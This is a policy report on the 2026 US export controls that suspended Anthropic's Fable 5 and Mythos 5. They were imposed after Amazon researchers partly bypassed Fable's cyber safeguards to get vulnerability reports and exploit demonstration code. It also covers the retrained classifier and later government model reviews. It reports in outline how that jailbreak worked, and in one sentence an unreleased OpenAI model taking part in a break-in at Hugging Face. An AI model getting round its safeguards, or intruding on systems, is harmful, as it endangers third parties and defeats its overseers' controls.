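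Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The safety of the public release therefore depended on Fable 5's safeguards.

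Testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours, and none had found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of hacking tasks at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that someone will probably find one eventually, and that narrower jailbreaks affect every safeguard in the industry. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

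### Amazon's warning

Some officials were already unhappy with Anthropic before the release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute, first reported by the Washington Post, over who could use the earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

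Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and it also sells access to Anthropic's models. After the release, Amazon's researchers found a way to get past part of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Bessent.

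It isn't clear whether Amazon volunteered the warning. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy mentioned the finding on a scheduled call about something else and that White House officials suggested he take it to Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was answering the administration's request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

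Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. If this account is correct, Amazon's warning was broader than the government's response, which applied to one company.

Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that "opened the full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. Neither outlet names the five companies or describes what they found.

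### The letter and the shutdown

On Friday morning Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials met to decide what to do. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". According to an Anthropic source, officials told the company at about 1 p.m. that it had 90 minutes to take both models down.

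Amodei then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. Officials urged him to withdraw the models voluntarily, but he did not.

Each side blames the other for what followed. Officials said that Anthropic dismissed their concerns and that they could not reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called the retreat story "absolutely false". A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything, but Trump adviser David Sacks wrote on X that Amodei had refused. Both sides agree on the decisive fact that Fable was still available when the deadline passed.

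Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

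Lutnick apparently wanted the worldwide shutdown. When Amodei called that night to say the letter meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The letter was on its face a rule about foreigners, but the official's account suggests that Lutnick used it to withdraw the models from Americans as well.

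Lutnick's letter gave no evidence for the risk it cited, which was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports this risk from a copy of the letter that Reuters had seen. The concern fits poorly with a jailbreak found by an American company. It fits rather better with an explanation in Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026), which cites one person who said the controls came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says officials did not raise Chinese access in these conversations. The earlier dispute over the Korean firm makes the explanation more believable, but it still rests on a single anonymous source.

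### What the bypass revealed

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon could have obtained the same results from other models. It gave them the same tasks and reported that several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

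Only Anthropic has published these comparisons. Amazon has not released its report, and neither Amazon nor the government has published tests that would confirm or refute the comparisons. In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but did not mention the exploit code, which it disclosed on 30 June.

If the results are correct, the comparison is good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing out of Fable that they couldn't have got elsewhere. It doesn't show what a more ambitious user might have obtained with the same method on harder software. The flaws were already known and, by Anthropic's description, simple, so weaker and stronger models might both have found them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Officials told Fox Business that it exposed all of those abilities, but they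 have offered no public evidence.

Most of the government's on-the-record account comes from Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security. At a House hearing in July, he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. Neither gave dates or results. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick's letter went out the next afternoon, so any test of this bypass before the letter must have been quick.

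CAISI's findings are known only secondhand. Administration officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios said CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first round of fixes not good enough. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap that evaluators want closed.

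Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

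The open letter is weaker evidence about the bypass, because its signers relied on their general experience with AI models. They wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and building exploits (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). Anthropic says the opposite about Mythos 5. Anthropic's better argument was that Fable's safeguards blocked access to the special abilities.

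Politics may have mattered too. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that hiring Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", might have inflamed the dispute.

Anthropic and the government also disagreed about what to measure. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests that a government could apply. The first measures how much a model adds to what adversaries can already do, and the second considers only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models relies on the first test. Officials seem to have applied something closer to the second, although they also compared models with each other. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level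 would have to go through the administration.

If the main concern is the underlying model, a way to bypass Fable's safeguards is alarming even when the first outputs obtained through it are ordinary. Hoefer notes that a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread, which is a good reason to act early. But no model will satisfy a government that treats every bypass as grounds for a recall, because testers can find bypasses in every model. Officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, but they eventually accepted much less.

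### The new classifier

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend for talks. The talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June but later resumed, with co-founder Tom Brown taking a leading part. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction (Fortune (2026)).

Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, when he wrote in a letter to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption covered organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable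 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This made some sense, because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5.

Fable's return depended on a change to its classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look like harmful hacking. To miss fewer dangerous requests, Anthropic had set the classifiers to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which it called a "safety margin". In Anthropic's view, Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do tasks within this margin, but not the dangerous tasks the classifiers were meant to stop.

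Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Moussouris had written that the bypass could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but she was right that the model would become less useful, because the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has promised to reduce these errors but did not say how common they are, so outsiders cannot judge whether the added protection justifies them.

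When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. The repair may therefore mainly have changed which model performs the tasks in Amazon's report. It protects the public more if the same technique could also have drawn stronger help from Fable, but nobody has publicly tested whether it could.

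On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, but did not publish it. Fable was back online the next day. The wider group of Glasswing partners, including those abroad, still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the government discussed their access.

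### Anthropic's commitments

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick noted that Anthropic "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic set out its side four days later.

- For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give the government expanded access before broad release, both to the model and to its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the testing.
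- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and join the Treasury's clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

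Several of these promises build on work Anthropic was already doing, including nearly two years of testing with government evaluators. The promise to let officials test the safeguards early is most relevant to the June dispute, which was about Fable's safeguards and hardly at all about whether the underlying model was dangerous. In its post, Anthropic does not say how long officials will have with a model, or what happens if they dislike what they find.

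### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic also argued that developers and governments had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria. The first two cover what an attacker gains, and the other two cover how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

Anthropic did not publish scores for the Amazon case. The last column of the table applies its criteria to the public facts.

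| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do things that existing tools, including weaker models, cannot | Low, if Anthropic's comparisons are right; high, if officials were right that it opened the model's full abilities |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of offensive task | Low on Anthropic's account, since it mostly produced reports of flaws; high on the officials' account |
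| Ease of weaponization | Turning the jailbreak into an attack takes little skill or effort | Fairly high, because the technique was simple, though an attacker would still have to turn a flaw into a working break-in |
| Discoverability | Others can easily find or obtain the technique | High, because it needed no specialist knowledge and the press had described it within days |

The overall result depends on how the four scores are combined, and Anthropic's June proposal doesn't give a rule. Suppose each criterion runs from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and the bypass gets 1, 1, 3 and 3 on Anthropic's version of the facts. The scores add up to 8 out of a possible 12, which looks fairly serious, but multiply to 9 out of 81, which looks minor. Multiplication probably reflects the danger better, since an easy and well-known trick does little harm if it gives attackers nothing new. On the officials' version,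 all four scores are 3, so the bypass gets the maximum score under either rule.

With a shared scale, officials and Anthropic would have known which tests to run, and an afternoon of tests on other models might have been more useful than three phone calls. The scale would not have settled the argument in June, because the two sides disagreed about the facts behind the first two scores.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how fast it must respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it will begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. It also created a team to watch for reports around the clock and invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable.

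### The two legal grounds

Lawyers could examine the government's reasoning after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds.

One provision is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the next part of the section requires for such controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026)). Kessler told the House in July that there had been no interagency review. He said is-informed letters do not need one, but that answer concerns the type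 of letter and leaves open whether the procedure in section 4817 applied.

The other ground is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence service in certain countries will obtain an exported item. Before the letter was public, Just Security had guessed that Commerce was using its similar power over weapons of mass destruction. The military-intelligence rule is a closer fit for a model that can find zero-days, and Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the risk had some basis in the public record. But the rule concerns listed countries such as China and Russia, while Lutnick's requirement applied to every foreigner in the world, including Canadians. Mayer Brown calls that breadth "without precedent".

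Both grounds also require an export. The regulations cover sending an item abroad and the "deemed export", which is the release of technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States. The law treats that release as an export to the person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of Fable's weights would probably count, but an ordinary user receives only answers from a server.

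The bureau had consistently treated remote use of this kind as not being an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that cloud-computing companies have relied on ever since. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent the letter. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the export laws to remote access, which would have had little purpose if Commerce already had that power.

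Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Commerce could argue in response that access to a model amounts to a slow release of the technology, because a rival can train a copy on the model's answers to a huge number of questions. This practice, called distillation, does happen, and Anthropic has often complained about it. But under the regulations, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The bureau also wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

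In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some equipment and software for cyberattacks is controlled. A model's answer explaining how to build such an attack might therefore itself be an export. On this theory, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards were letting such answers through, so the legal question would depend on the disputed facts about the bypass. The letter did not use this argument, since it imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves.

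Rozenshtein nevertheless found the legal framework "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI was harsher, telling Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock seems to have the better case on the central point. Commerce might have defended a control on the weights, or on access from China, but the letter went far beyond both, and its treatment of remote access contradicts the bureau's own published opinions.

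### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic objected that the order did not follow a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts, but it did not go to court. Its customer Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. On 23 June, Legion sued in federal court in Washington, DC, asking a judge to cancel the order and saying it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

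Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. It also cited a federal limit on sanctions that protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on these arguments. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

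Commerce withdrew the controls without conceding that it had lacked the authority to impose them. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order.

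## Reviews and requests after the executive order

From late June to early December 2026, federal officials influenced AI releases mostly by making requests to companies. They had just shown with Fable 5 that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market in an afternoon. OpenAI was the next company they approached, and it agreed to their request. The table separates the measures a company had to obey from those it could lawfully refuse.

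| When | Measure | Binding on the company? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce's licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, until Commerce withdrew it on 30 June |
| Late June | White House request that OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 | No |
| 14 July | Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | No |
| By 1 August | Framework for giving the government early access to covered frontier models | No |
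| Under the June order | The NSA's decision on whether a model counts as covered | The company has no say, but the label alone creates no duty |
| Reported in December | NSA request that Anthropic and OpenAI pause cryptography research | No, as reported |

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The Information reported that on 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that only a small group of partners would get the company's next model at first, because the government had asked for a staggered release. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman also discussed the model that day with Lutnick, who reportedly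 wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results support that description. Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text. During the Fable dispute, an official had said that any model at Mythos' level would have to go through the administration. Officials had no quarrel with OpenAI, so their applying the same standard to it weakens the theory that they had acted against Anthropic only out of hostility.

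Officials still treated the two companies very differently, making a request of OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 but giving Anthropic an order three days after it launched Fable. This may be partly because OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, although Anthropic had also reportedly told officials about Fable several times before launch.

The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, instead describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials received a list without approving anyone on it. The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own staff. OpenAI had thought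 it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI complied but objected publicly, saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and people defending networks. It accepted the limits because it saw them as the surest route to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, saying that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. But in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, Altman said the company had been planning an "open access launch" that day, so there would probably have been no limited stage without the request.

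CAISI tested the model over the following days, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a limited stage of 13 days. Including the earlier previews, officials had been familiar with the model for about six weeks.

That schedule roughly resembles the one in Trump's June order, under which officials can have a model for up to 30 days before its first outside partners do. But in the early previews, officials may have had only meetings and demonstrations, with no chance to test the model themselves.

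A White House official rejected the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This was legally correct, since nothing prohibited OpenAI from launching on 26 June. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI also called its case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But the official's statement is a poor description of what happened, because officials approved individual customers and Commerce's controls on Fable were still in force when they made the request. A company in OpenAI's position could not refuse without risking a second letter from Lutnick.

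### Who chose the early users

The government remained interested in who got early access to models after the controls on Anthropic ended. Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again, and the administration was keeping the most powerful models from allied countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Officials were meanwhile negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies. The subjects included benchmarks, timelines and who could have access, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

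On 17 July CNBC went further, citing two people who said the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic had previously made that choice through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. One person said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases of this kind. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also cites a person who said the new vulnerability clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official again replied that the government does not approve releases and that all testing is voluntary.

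Other outlets repeated the story, but their coverage adds no evidence. For example, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), published in The Next Web, relied on CNBC's sources. The general claim is still well supported for two models, because Lutnick had attached a list of permitted users to his letter on Mythos 5 and officials had approved the first customers for GPT-5.6.

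The claim about the clearinghouse is weaker. The June order covers trusted partners in its section on early access to models, and the clearinghouse in a separate section on repairing software. The White House did not mention access to models when it launched the clearinghouse, so CNBC's source may have conflated the two schemes. The companies' own programmes also continued. In October Anthropic was still running Glasswing and made it part of a larger programme.

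### Gold Eagle

The order had given the Treasury until 2 July to form the clearinghouse. The administration announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already taking in reports of flaws and ranking them (White House, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026). Judging by the officials' description in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a flaw passes through four stages.

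1. A company or agency submits it through an intake platform, which the government built with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
2. Staff check that nobody else is already working on the same flaw, and confirm that it is real.
3. Engineers from industry and government decide how urgent it is and work on a fix.
4. A coordination hub passes the details to the organisations that need them.

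Officials also planned to use closed models such as Mythos to look for flaws. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had lifted its controls on the newest version of Mythos.

The fourth stage was unfinished at the launch, and administrators were still designing a way to distribute the information without leaks. This may be the hardest part of the project, because a central store of confirmed, unfixed flaws would be very valuable to an attacker, and each organisation that receives its contents is another place they could be stolen from.

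Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record. The administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything.

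Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate. A cybersecurity lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that submitting flaws could expose a bank to regulatory action or lawsuits. A submission is a dated record that the bank knew about a weakness, which would look bad if criminals exploited the weakness before the bank fixed it.

Gold Eagle depended on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal claims when they share information about cyber threats. The act was due to expire in September, and only Congress could renew it. A senior official told reporters that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

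A month after the launch, experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. This seems a fair assessment. By June the Glasswing partners had found flaws faster than anyone could repair them. A good ranking helps with such a backlog, but someone still has to write each patch, and every affected organisation has to install it.

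### The unpublished framework

On Monday 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline, but did not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies at staff-level meetings. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those attending. Companies that were not invited learned about the contents from the press.

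Only part of this secrecy comes from classification. The June order classifies the benchmark for hacking ability, and the threshold that makes a model "covered" is also classified. The order does not classify the framework itself, but officials chose not to publish it. In *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, one official told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

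People familiar with the meetings told the Daily Signal that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a public-records request for the document. The White House had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from left and right was by then asking for its publication.

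What outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. The fullest account is in Axios.

- **Scope.** The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- **Access.** The government can review a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several agencies take part, with no single office in charge.
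- **Security.** The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
- **Timing.** Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release and discouraged early versions.

The preference for nearly finished models makes sense after the Fable dispute, which was about safeguards. Developers often add or adjust safeguards late, so testing an early version would reveal little about the product the public gets. The disadvantage is that officials discover any problem when the company already has a launch date and customers waiting, which is when a delay is most expensive.

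Late review also doesn't cover the period when only the developer uses a model. In July, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A government review just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

One reported rule might apply to such internal use. Axios reports that during the 30 days, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the rule would hinder AI companies, which use their newest models for their own programming and research. But the June order called for protection against insiders who might steal or leak a model while the government has it, so the rule may instead limit which government employees can use the model, which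 would be an ordinary precaution.

#### Open-weight models

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people, that the framework does not apply to open-weight models, and Axios' sources agree. According to Axios, nothing in the text may be read as restricting open models after their release. Officials told companies at the meetings that the framework might cover such models later, according to the Daily Signal.

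The exemption is odd for a policy about hacking, because a developer can correct a closed model after release but cannot recall open weights. It makes less practical difference than it seems to, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and their developers were unlikely to give them to the NSA voluntarily. According to CNBC, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 in July. No version of the framework would have delayed its release.

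The exemption therefore mainly affects American developers of open models, such as Nvidia. They avoid a review, but Nolan reports that some worry customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies left out of the briefings may also decline to volunteer for a process they know too little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

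#### Which models went through it

GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber both came out before the framework existed. Google said on 21 July that it had given its model to the government before release. The framework's effect on later models is much harder to follow, because neither the government nor a developer has to announce a review, its length or its result. Outsiders therefore depend on company statements and leaks.

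CAISI's published evaluations might once have filled this gap. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Sen. Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Cairncross's office had just asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

### The NSA and "all the models"

The June order tells the NSA to assess AI models' hacking abilities whether or not developers take part, and developers may never learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all," wrote Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group. Under the order, the label has no further consequence for a company that refuses early access, but it could matter elsewhere, for example if Commerce cited it when imposing an export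 control.

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference audience that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. He did not name any companies or say whether the NSA had received an unreleased model, and his remarks did not establish that the early-access programme was fully working or that any company had submitted a model to it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers, or getting access to test the security of classified networks.

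Kosiba was probably talking about buying and using models at least as much as about reviewing them. In June a separate national-security directive had required intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, and to avoid depending on one supplier. The NSA had just experienced the risk of such dependence when parts of the agency temporarily lost Mythos 5 during Commerce's dispute with Anthropic.

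The agency was also considering offensive uses. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, it was testing Mythos on the defences of American military networks and on its ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency that decides which models are dangerous enough for special treatment therefore has its own use for their dangerous abilities. It gains if the government gets a model early and foreign rivals get it late, even when a quick public release would help American defenders more. Kosiba promised that people would check that the agency's use of AI complied with surveillance law, but those checks would not address this conflict of interest.

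### The Super Intelligence Force and Trump's statements

Trump's remarks in the autumn gave officials little firm guidance. On 14 September he dismissed the fear that AI will destroy humanity as a "hoax", according to the Associated Press (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that on 4 October he announced a federal AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. This was the second time in four months that Trump had given an intelligence official a leading part in AI policy, after the NSA's role in the June order.

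In early November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI has "bad elements" that need careful handling, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

These statements conflict less than they appear to. The "hoax" referred to human extinction, and a person can reject that fear and still worry about hackers. Guardrails without robust regulation is also a fair description of what the president's officials had been doing since June, when they began making requests of individual companies and writing voluntary rules. That approach lets him restrain a model that worries him without supporting a law that would bind the whole industry. It also leaves developers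 uncertain, because his view of the danger can change between the start of a model's training and its release.

### HAWK and the December cryptography findings

Most of these measures concerned who could use a finished model. In December the government's requests extended to developers' research with unreleased models.

On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or software update really comes from the claimed sender. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of the cryptography now in use. Experts had examined it for two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one researcher working with Mythos Preview needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find the attack, which effectively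 halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

Halving is worse than it sounds, because cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. At half the strength it takes 2<sup>64</sup>, so the work shrinks by a factor of

2<sup>128</sup> ÷ 2<sup>64</sup> = 2<sup>64</sup> ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Publishing the attack kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard, and it endangered no one because nobody had deployed HAWK.

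The next findings concerned cryptography that people rely on. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

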